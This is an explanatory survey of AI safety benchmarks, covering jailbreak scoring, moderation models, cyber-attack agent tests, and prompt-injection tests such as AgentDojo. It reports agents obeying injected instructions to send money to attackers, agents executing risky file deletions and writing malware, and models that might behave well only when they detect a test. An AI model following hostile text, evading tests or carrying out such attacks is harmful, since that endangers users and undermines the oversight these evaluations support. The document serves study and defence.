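Wang and colleagues tested the robustness of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on Adversarial GLUE, a text benchmark from the track's first year. It contains ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, with wording altered to mislead the model. GPT-4 got 78.2% right and GPT-3.5 67.4%, compared with 65.8% for the best earlier system. They then generated new misleading texts by attacking smaller open models, and GPT-4's score fell to 55.6% on the hardest set. As with the image classifiers, how robust the models appeared depended on how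 recent and strong the attacks were.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supplies data for both training and testing safer chatbots. More than 70 paid annotators read pairs of a provocative question and a chatbot's answer, and checked them against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They labelled a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The dataset contains 99,734 distinct pairs, built from 16,851 questions. Its headline size of 333,963 pairs counts repeated labels, as an average of 3.34 annotators labelled each pair. Annotators labelled about 55% of the pairs unsafe.

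The annotators also ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which was the main novelty. A clear recipe for an illegal drug is very helpful to the person who asks for it and very harmful. If annotators have to give it one overall rating, each must decide how to weigh the two qualities. Ji and colleagues trained a model on the two rankings separately and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers 85.6% of the time for helpfulness and 82.6% for harmlessness. Training on a single combined ranking gave 65.1% and 68.6%.

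The annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which answer was less harmful, where guessing would give about 50%. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, so a more varied group might well have agreed even less. The dataset is therefore sound enough for telling safe answers from unsafe ones, but not very reliable for fine distinctions in how harmful two answers are.

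Ji and colleagues used 140 further prompts, ten in each category, to test four chatbots: two versions of Alpaca, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. Human annotators, GPT-4 and a moderation model that the team had trained on its own data judged the answers. All three rated the Alpaca models as less safe and Vicuna-7B as about as safe as GPT-3.5. Their ratings differed most for the Alpaca models, which is a problem because a tester most needs a reliable judge when a model gives many dubious answers.

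### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack on a chatbot by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what it should refuse to do. This rate depends on what testers count as success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most earlier researchers had used poor criteria and so overstated how well their attacks worked.

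Many earlier researchers had counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a successful attack. A program can detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". However, a chatbot under attack may not refuse but still produce nonsense, change the subject or give advice too vague to use. In one earlier paper, researchers had reported that an attack based on translation succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they found that the full answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

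They proposed a judge that scores usefulness to the attacker. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. Software converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the final score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both counts.

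Suppose a tester tries an attack on 100 harmful requests. The chatbot refuses 20, gives worthless answers to 60, partly useful answers to 12 and complete answers to 8. Each partly useful answer gets 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing, which convert to 0.25 and 0.5, so its score is the average, 0.375.

| Method of judging | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count every answer that isn't a refusal | (60 + 12 + 8) / 100 | 80% |
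| Count every answer with some useful content | (12 + 8) / 100 | 20% |
| Count only complete answers | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Average StrongREJECT score | (12 × 0.375 + 8 × 1) / 100 | 0.125 |

The chatbot's answers are the same in every row, yet a researcher promoting the attack could truthfully report 80% and a developer defending the chatbot 8%.

### Comparing judges with people

To see which judges come closest to human opinion, Souly and colleagues ran 17 attacks on four models. Few of the attacks got harmful answers from the first three models they tried, so they added Dolphin, a model that its developers had trained to answer harmful requests. Five people rated the answers to 60 requests, and the researchers took the median rating of each, which gave them 1,361 rated answers. They then compared nine automated judges with the human ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for six of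 them were as follows:

| Judge | Average over- or underestimate | Average error on answers that people found at least partly harmful | Match with people's ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4, asked how harmful the answer is | +0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
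| StrongREJECT, language model with scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

(In the last column, which covers attacks on GPT-3.5, 1 means the same order as people's, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.)

The phrase search overestimated how well the attacks worked by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank weaker attacks above stronger ones, so a researcher relying on it could have spent months improving a weaker attack, or a developer could have blocked a weaker one first.

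The advantage of StrongREJECT is narrower than its average error suggests. On answers that people found at least partly harmful, GPT-4 with a simple question was about as accurate, and the difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is well within the margin of error. StrongREJECT did better mainly because it correctly scored worthless answers as worthless. It was also only slightly better than the classifier from HarmBench, another benchmark released at about the same time. The human raters were scoring usefulness to an attacker, which Souly and colleagues had built their judge to measure, so judges built for other purposes were at a disadvantage. The evidence against phrase searches is still strong, because no plausible human standard would treat gibberish as a successful attack.

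### Why attacks produce bad answers

Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks make a chatbot less competent as well as less likely to refuse. They tested this in two experiments where refusal was not an issue, because a low score from an ordinary chatbot attacked with harmful requests could mean either a refusal or a poor answer.

In the first experiment, they applied the attacks to all 313 harmful requests in their dataset and gave them to Dolphin, a model that answers such requests even without an attack. Any difference in score between attacks therefore had to come from the quality of the answers. In the second, they applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. The phrase search ranked attacks so badly because it gave the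 highest scores to those that did the most damage to the answers.

The tendency has exceptions, and these matter most for safety. Of 37 attacks tested on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective used one language model to attack another and often drew out detailed answers. Only two attacks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, with scores of 0.74 and 0.55. But when the researchers took the most successful attack for each request, the averages rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models. Picking the best of 37 scores also picks up some of the judge's mistakes, so the true figures are probably a little lower. Even so, an attacker who tried them all could get answers to almost every request in the dataset, which a success rate averaged over single attempts would not show.

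### Choosing the requests

The choice of requests can distort a success rate as much as the choice of judge. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular earlier set, asked how to make a bomb, so an attack that happened to work on that subject would have gained nearly five percentage points. Other sets included questions that nobody could answer, such as whether unspecified symptoms meant cancer, and questions that chatbots readily answer, such as one about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places.

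The 313 StrongREJECT requests fall into six categories, with at least 50 in each. The researchers kept only requests that the leading models refused when asked directly and that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check, and publishing them reveals little. But it also means that a high score is evidence that the chatbot's restrictions have failed, not that it can provide rare or expert knowledge.

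"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" calculates that 313 requests are enough to estimate an attack's average score to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence. The paper considers a set of this size adequate for comparing attacks during development, but too small to measure a model's robustness definitively.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same confusion by standardising the whole test. Chao and colleagues said researchers calculated costs and success rates in ways that could not be compared, and often withheld the prompts or code needed to repeat the work. They provided 100 harmful behaviours, fixed system prompts and scoring functions, a definition of what the attacker may do, a growing collection of attack prompts, and a leaderboard for attacks and defences.

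JailbreakBench shares five of RobustBench's eight authors and takes much the same approach, with a fixed threat model, a common scoring method and a public ranking that others can update. However, it tests only 100 behaviours. If these are a random sample, an observed success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences on the leaderboard mean little. The track published StrongREJECT in the same year, but it uses different requests and scoring, so rates from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

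### Refusals and moderation models

A chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect score on the tests of harmful answers described so far, so testers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests. For example, if someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a judge that looks only for harm would rate a useful answer and a mistaken lecture about violence the same, because neither is harmful.

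In *WildGuard* (2024), Han, Rao and colleagues built a model that separately judges whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. They trained it on about 87,000 mostly synthetic examples, including direct and disguised requests. GPT-4 checked many of the training labels, and people who audited 500 of them agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of refusals, 92% of harmful requests and 82% of harmful answers. Han, Rao and colleagues also released a test set of 5,299 items labelled by people.

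Han and colleagues compared several judges on 449 answers to requests from an existing test of excessive refusal. The F1 scores below are high only if a judge finds most refusals and rarely labels other answers as refusals.

| Judge | F1 score for detecting refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.1 |
| WildGuard | 92.8 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer, an open model trained to detect refusals | 74.3 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 71.0 |
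| Llama-Guard2, an open model trained to detect harm | 64.1 |

The phrase search was unreliable for measuring harm and also did poorly at the narrower task of finding refusals. A chatbot can refuse without using a stock phrase, or begin with a warning and then comply. The purpose-built open model was only slightly better. GPT-4 was best, but it is a commercial service that costs money and can change without notice, so a researcher who reruns a test a year later may get a different success rate from the same answers.

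Han and colleagues also tried their model as a filter between a chatbot and its users. The success rate of attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the filter did not make the system refuse too many harmless requests. This figure applies only to the attacks they tried, and someone who knows about the filter can design attacks against it, as happened repeatedly with defences for image classifiers.

Judges may also do worse on unfamiliar data. BeaverDam, the moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained for BeaverTails, had an F1 score of 89.9 for finding harmful answers in BeaverTails, better than GPT-4 and WildGuard. On answers from HarmBench it scored 58.4, while GPT-4 and WildGuard both scored about 86. A team that validates a judge only on its own dataset can easily overestimate how well the judge works on other data.

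The track published *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which criticises the risk categories used in many of these tests. Kang and colleagues argued that researchers often make up their own list of risks when they test guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. As a result, the tests don't match the rules that organisations have to follow, and they tend to miss risks specific to particular fields. Kang and colleagues instead used written safety policies to build a dataset across many domains.

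The objection applies to several of the papers above. Ji and colleagues used 14 categories of harm, Han and colleagues 13, and Souly and colleagues six. Souly and colleagues took theirs from the usage policies of five AI companies, and Chao and colleagues matched their behaviours to OpenAI's policies. But companies write such policies partly for commercial and legal reasons, and they change them. For example, Souly and colleagues noted that OpenAI had recently dropped its ban on military uses. A benchmark based on these policies can therefore go out of date even if the models and what is harmful stay the same.

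### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA, the best-known test of truthfulness in language models, appeared at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), outside the track. Many of its 817 questions are about popular misconceptions, so a model that imitates what people write will often answer falsely.

The computer science bibliography dblp lists related work in the track's first volume (*1st NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks 2021*, 2021), including FEVEROUS, a dataset for checking claims against text and tables, and CREAK, which concerns commonsense reasoning about named people and things. Both test whether a system can recognise a false claim, which is a different ability from answering truthfully. A chatbot might correctly mark a rumour as false when asked to check it and still repeat it in conversation.

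In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events that were probably too recent to be in their training data. GPT-4 was better at responding that it did not know, while GPT-3.5 was more likely to make up an answer. This was one part of one of the eight areas they tested, and it covered only recent events, though a model can also be confidently wrong about older ones.

The later papers on harmful answers mostly treat falsehood as a type of forbidden content. BeaverTails has a category for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, WildGuard one for misinformation, and StrongREJECT one for disinformation and deception. A refusal is the ideal response to the StrongREJECT requests, such as writing fake news. But someone who asks an honest question about vaccines needs a correct answer, which a refusal doesn't provide. A good score in these categories is therefore weak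 evidence that a chatbot is truthful.

### Can the older tests still separate models?

Most of the scores above are for old models. DecodingTrust's main results describe two models from March 2023, and the text-game results describe an agent that used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. RobustBench ranks image classifiers and can't rank chatbots. The 140 test prompts in BeaverTails were already too few or too easy in 2023 to distinguish Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from GPT-3.5.

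StrongREJECT can distinguish between models only with attacks of moderate strength, and those go out of date. Souly and colleagues selected requests that the leading models of the day refused, so nearly every well-trained model should score close to zero when asked directly. Choosing the best of the 37 attacks for each request gave three very different models almost the same score. Two of the attacks in the 2024 comparison worked well on GPT-3.5 but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because developers had trained the newer models against them. Running the same 37 attacks on a current model would show only whether it resists attacks from 2024.

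Tests for moderation models have probably stayed useful for longer. In 2025, *BingoGuard* (Yin and colleagues) reported a model that beat WildGuard by 4.3% on a group of benchmarks that included WildGuard's own test set, so there was still room for improvement a year after the test set's publication. That room may be smaller than the scores imply, because the labels are uncertain. Three people labelled each item in the test set, and their agreement on whether an answer was harmful was only moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Han and colleagues used majority votes and removed items on which no two annotators agreed, which helps. But when two people called an answer harmful and the third did not, a moderation model that agrees with the third is marked wrong, perhaps unfairly.

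## Which tests of dangerous capabilities and AI agents has the track published?

From 2024, the track also published tests that require an AI system to carry out a task instead of answering a question. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model with tools for running programs, reading files or sending messages. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. The tester puts the system in a simulated environment, such as an isolated computer with a web server to break into, and then checks what has changed in that environment.

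Many of these tests are about computer security. Some are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something hazardous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A high score may be a cause for concern, because criminals can use the same skill that helps a company find flaws in its own website.

### What a system can do and what it would do

Most of the chatbot tests from 2023 and 2024 measured behaviour by asking for something harmful and recording whether the model complied. Capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of whether it is willing. *PropensityBench*, which ICLR published in 2026, argues that safety evaluations have come to concentrate on capability and neglect what a model would do if it had dangerous abilities. It gives models simulated versions of such abilities in 5,874 scenarios to find out which models would misuse them.

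A refusal is a good result in a behaviour test, but in a capability test it is missing data, because an attacker may find a way round it and the tester wants to know what the model could then do. Capability tests are therefore better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. An agent that breaks into a server is evidently able to, whereas a failure may be due to a lack of skill, a refusal, a lack of time or the wrong tools.

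The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, said creating cyber evaluations was needlessly complex because every team has to set up its own isolated machines, connect the agent and write scripts to run it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) searched the literature from April 2023 to March 2026 and found 40 benchmarks that tested agents, explicitly measured safety and gave enough detail for others to repeat the test.

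The track's checks on data also suit agent tests poorly. NeurIPS does not ask authors to host a dataset if they contribute an environment or codebase that others can run. The automated report on links and files therefore covers little of such a paper, and reviewers have to judge the code.

### Hacking puzzles

Security students practise in capture-the-flag contests, in which each puzzle hides a string of characters, the flag, behind some protection that the player must defeat. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 such puzzles from contests that New York University ran between 2017 and 2023. The team started with 568 puzzles and kept those it had checked by hand and found still solvable.

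The agent works in a Linux container, a sealed-off software environment, with standard security tools, including a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like its source code. The agent can submit a flag for checking or give up. Scoring needs no judge because the flag is either right or wrong. Shao and colleagues gave each of five models five attempts at every puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

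| Category | Puzzles | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering (working out what a program does) | 51 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacks on compiled programs | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Websites | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital forensics | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total solved | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

(The paper gives percentages by category, and the counts follow from them.)

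The best model solved 5% of the puzzles, and the two open models, Mixtral and Llama 3, solved none. It isn't clear how much of this was due to a lack of skill. Claude 3 gave up in 53% of its failures and GPT-4 in 38%, and scores might have been higher on a version of the test without that option. Mixtral and Llama 3 had no built-in tool calling, so the software had to translate for them, and all their failures were wrong answers.

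Shao and colleagues also compared the models with human teams. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the median of 1,321 among 53 teams. It solved only 4% of the benchmark overall, but a single puzzle can be worth up to 500 points, so it may have needed only three to reach that score. None of the three models scored any points in the 2023 final.

Counting the best of five attempts raises an erratic model's score. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This seems the right way to count for a risk assessment, since an attacker can usually try again easily. A company that wanted to rely on the model to check its own systems would care more about the 10% success rate on a single attempt.

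Attackers can also improve the agent between attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that most audits of leading models ignore this. Hackers have a financial motive to refine an agent step by step, and they can do so because they get a clear signal when an attack works. If Wei and colleagues are right, testing an agent as its developer supplied it tends to understate the risk.

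### Real bugs with a price

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real open-source systems instead of capture-the-flag puzzles, which are designed to be solvable. It includes 40 bugs for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. *MobileCybench* (2026), a later benchmark of attacks on phone apps, cites the paper as part of the track's 2025 proceedings.

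Each bug has three tasks. In "Detect", the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. In "Exploit", it also gets a description of the bug and must produce a working attack. In "Patch", it must repair the code. One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another organisation's project because the software did not check who had made the request.

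Detection is the hardest to score because the agent may find any flaw at all. Zhang and colleagues run the agent's attack on the original system, and then on copies that each have one known bug repaired. If the attack works on the original but fails on the copy with the Lunary permission check added, the agent must have found the missing check. An attack also counts if it visibly damages the system, such as by making the server unavailable.

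The drawback is that an agent might get no credit for finding a flaw nobody knew about, even though that would be the most worrying result the test could produce. Its attack would work on all the repaired copies, so it would count only if it also tripped one of the damage checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring covers only the bugs they have added.

The researchers gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. Three were commercial coding tools: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and two versions of OpenAI's Codex CLI. The other five each combined a language model with a simple program the researchers wrote to let the model type commands.

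| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Simple agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Simple agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
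| Simple agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Each of the 40 bugs is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the differences in the first column amount to at most five bugs. The differences in the last column are much larger. OpenAI's o3-high repaired 90% of the bugs when run in Codex and 35% when run in the simple agent, so any claim about how well it repairs software needs to specify which tools it had.

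Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at repairs when run in Claude Code but better at attacks when run in the simple agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial products such as Claude Code are built for editing code and that their extra tools may get in the way when writing an attack.

Zhang and colleagues describe the commercial agents as stronger in defence than in offence. The scoring may partly explain this. A repair passes if it blocks one known attack and the system still works, so an agent can pass without blocking every way to exploit the bug. They accept that their checks could miss incomplete repairs.

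Refusals also lowered some scores. Codex refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, while the simple agent with o3-high refused 0.37% of the time and the other agents never did. The simple agents may have refused less often because their instructions told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty, a claim that a user with bad intentions could also make.

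The prices are meant to show economic impact. Zhang and colleagues report that agents completed repairs worth $69,508, but this total combines all eight agents and so counts the same bugs several times. The highest total for a single agent was $14,422, for 36 of the 40 bugs. The largest bounty alone was $30,485, so apparently no agent repaired that bug. The detection total of $9,700 also counts bugs more than once, but it is unlikely to reflect memorised bug reports, because $7,920 of it came from bugs that became public after the models' training data ended.

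To keep the test useful as agents improve, Zhang and colleagues vary how much they tell the agent about the weakness. It may get no hint, the general type of weakness, the type plus the title of the bug report, or the whole report. Agents did better with more information. Once the easier versions no longer distinguish between agents, testers can move to versions with fewer hints.

### Agents told to do harm

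Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) mostly measured behaviour in *RedCode*. They asked coding agents to carry out risky operations, such as deleting an important system file, and recorded whether the agents obeyed. They tested 19 language models in three agent frameworks.

The main part has 4,050 prompts, but they cover only 25 kinds of risk. Guo and colleagues made 30 Python examples of each risk, with language models writing most of the variants. They translated the examples for 20 of the risks into Bash, the command language of Linux, which brought the total to 1,350 pieces of code. They then presented each piece as code, as a short summary and as a detailed description. An agent that handles one risk badly may therefore fail up to 180 prompts for the same reason.

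Every prompt has its own container and evaluation script. After the agent finishes, the script checks whether the file is actually gone and records a refusal, a failed attempt or a successful one. Guo and colleagues chose scripts because a language model acting as judge can make mistakes, and an agent's account of its own actions may omit important details.

The agents carried out many of the risky requests. They refused more often when the operation affected the operating system or files than when the code was merely faulty, and they obeyed requests in ordinary language more often than the same requests written as code. Developers may have trained the models to recognise dangerous commands but not plain descriptions of the same acts, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

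The second part of RedCode contains 160 prompts that ask for malicious software from eight families, and it measures both willingness and skill. Agents built on stronger models such as GPT-4 refused more of the risky operations in the first part, but wrote more sophisticated and effective malicious software in the second. A single safety score averaged over both parts would have hidden this difference.

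### Agents that read hostile text

An agent that reads its owner's email also reads messages from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such messages. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces to measure how often this happens. In each of them, they paired every ordinary task with every goal an attacker might have:

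| Workplace | User's tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and documents | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack, a messaging service for teams | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A user might ask an agent to pay a bill when the file containing the bill also contains an attacker's instruction to send money to someone else. Debenedetti and colleagues first record whether the agent can pay the bill without the attack. They then add the attack and record whether the agent still pays the bill correctly without harmful side effects, and separately whether the attacker gets the money. An agent that does nothing when attacked sends the attacker no money but also leaves the user's bill unpaid.

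Programs check the results by inspecting the simulated accounts and inboxes. A language model would be a poor judge because it would have to read the hostile text and might be manipulated by it too, a problem that doesn't arise in tests of chatbots.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with a message saying that the agent had to do the attacker's task first. Against GPT-4o, this worked in 47.7% of cases. In the Slack workplace it worked 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read there. One travel task never worked. The agent had to book an expensive hotel and also send out the user's personal details, and it often did only one of the two. (The paper's introduction puts the success rate against the best agents below 25%, which is hard to square with the detailed results for GPT-4o. It may date from an earlier version.)

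More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often failed to carry out instructions from either the attacker or the user. The agents in the text games had looked safer for the same reason.

In the most effective defence, the agent chose the tools it would need before reading anything from outside, and gave up access to the rest. An agent asked only to summarise emails, for example, would give up the tool for sending them. This cut the attacker's success rate to 7.5%. The defence doesn't help when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, as in 17% of the test cases, or when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need.

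All these results are for attacks that the researchers had thought of themselves. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) invited outsiders to attack agents based on 22 leading models. Over one month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or in about 3% of attempts. When the researchers made a benchmark from the collected attacks, the attack success rate was close to 100%.

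Zou and colleagues found almost no relation between how well an agent resisted attacks and its capability, size or computing budget. AgentDojo found a different pattern, but the two results are compatible, because some models in 2024 were too weak to follow an attacker's instructions, while by 2025 the leading models could probably all do so. Neither result is a reason to expect models to become safe just by becoming more capable.

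The organisers have since held another competition, in which attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack on each model succeeded. The accompanying paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

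The track has also published the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is talking to a user or being tested. This knowledge is useful, but a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Another related benchmark from the track, OS-Harm (2025), tests agents that operate a computer's desktop. It covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and harmful mistakes the agent makes on its own.

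### How quickly the results age

Capture-the-flag scores have gone out of date fastest. In 2024, the best model in NYU CTF Bench solved 5% of the puzzles in up to five attempts. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), AI models solved every challenge the researchers set, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used Claude Code with simple instructions that contained no real security expertise. Their puzzles were different from NYU CTF Bench's, so the two results don't measure progress on one scale, but the 5% is no longer good evidence that language models are bad at hacking.

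RAND also reports that neither novices nor fairly skilled users could complete some of the tasks with help from 2025 chatbots. The change therefore took about a year. It probably came from better agents as well as better models, since an agent can carry out the advice a chatbot would give.

The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* is more useful for comparing models on the same test, although the track did not publish it. The institute ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated networks. One attack takes 32 steps through a company's systems, and the other takes seven steps against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during the test brought a roughly equal gain in performance, with no sign of levelling off. A published score can therefore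 become too low even if nobody releases a new model, because someone else can run the same model with more computing power.

Others have kept adding to AgentDojo since it was published. *AgentDojo Inspect*, an extended version in the US government's data catalogue, adds attacker goals involving large-scale data theft and an environment in which the agent works at a command line. AgentDojo itself now includes the data-theft goals. Each new goal in the email workplace adds 40 test cases, one for every user task there. That probably explains much of the growth from 629 cases to the more than 900 that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. The additions keep the benchmark useful, but success rates from 2024 and 2026 cover different cases, so a reader comparing them has to check the version.

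### Hazards with little coverage

None of the capability tests above concerns biology or chemistry. The track's chatbot tests do include these subjects, but mostly as requests that a model should refuse, not as tests of expert knowledge. WMDP, the best-known set of questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, appeared at ICML in 2024.

Neither NeurIPS nor the papers discussed here explain the imbalance. One likely reason is that cyber tests are much easier to score. A program can check a flag or a deleted file in a second, and a container isolates any damage. Testers need specialists to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, and they can't let anyone try the advice. Machine learning researchers also usually know far more about software than about virology.

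Even in cybersecurity, the track has published only some of the benchmarks. ICLR published Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks that the British and American institutes and Anthropic have used to test models before release. It also published *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, far more than BountyBench's 40. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn an input that triggers a bug into a working attack, in 898 cases. The researchers list the paper's venue as NeurIPS 2026 but don't name a track.

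## Can a safety test be released openly and stay safe and useful?

NeurIPS publishes a new safety test in the track only if the authors make its main part public. This requirement suits a benchmark of harmless requests that chatbots wrongly refuse better than it suits questions about making pathogens, because a reader might learn something from those questions. Any published test also loses value if developers train their next models on its items.

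### The 2026 release rules

NeurIPS requires authors to release their data and code, with documentation, by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version of an accepted paper is due. If the data are not public by then, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and the proceedings. Until then, authors can share the data with reviewers through a private link. In 2021, some authors could delay release for up to a year after the submission deadline, which would have given a developer time to fix a weakness that a test had exposed. The 2026 rules do not include this option.

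Authors may leave some test items unpublished, as a private hold-out set, so that models cannot train on them. They must describe this set in the paper, and the public part of the test must be the main contribution. NeurIPS sets no minimum share for the public part, so reviewers must judge whether it would deserve a paper by itself.

NeurIPS allows gated access, in which people must pass an identity or purpose check to get the data, only when the public good requires it. Its example is still ethically sensitive medical data. Authors must use an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, gives access quickly and will last for many years. The procedure to follow is PhysioNet's, which admits anyone who has learned how to handle data about people and agrees to the rules. Authors can't use a gate for other purposes, such as making users sign a data transfer agreement,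 and NeurIPS can reject their paper without review if they do.

These hosting rules cover only new datasets. From authors who build a test environment, NeurIPS requires the code instead.

### The case for openness

Reviewers can check a test's items only if they can see them. If the items are public, other researchers can also repeat the test on newer models and look for mistakes the reviewers missed. StrongREJECT, for instance, could count the bomb-making prompts in AdvBench because AdvBench was public.

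Public hosting also helps keep data available. A dataset on a laboratory's own website may disappear when the student who maintains it graduates. More than 80% of the papers accepted in 2025 used one of NeurIPS's four preferred hosting sites, and another 13% used their own or other purpose-built hosting.

Releasing a benchmark openly also lets developers search their training data for test items. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that detects harmful text in Polish. Before reporting its results on public benchmarks, the researchers compared those benchmarks with their training data and found that they had trained the classifier on test items from one of them, PL-Guard. The classifier's F1 score for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and deliberately altering the wording did not lower its performance. The researchers attributed this to memorisation and excluded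 the results. They could not have made this comparison with a private benchmark, because neither they nor the evaluator would have had both the test items and the training data.

### How public items leak

Developers collect training text from the web, which includes copies of public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this contamination in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if the complete question and the reference answer both matched.

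| Base model | Leaked items, HumanEval (programming) | Leaked items, GPQA-Main (science) | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last in the adjusted averages. These averages do not estimate true ability, because a model might have solved some leaked items unaided and may have memorised others without writing them out. But the differences in leakage are far too large to come from the strictness of the matching.

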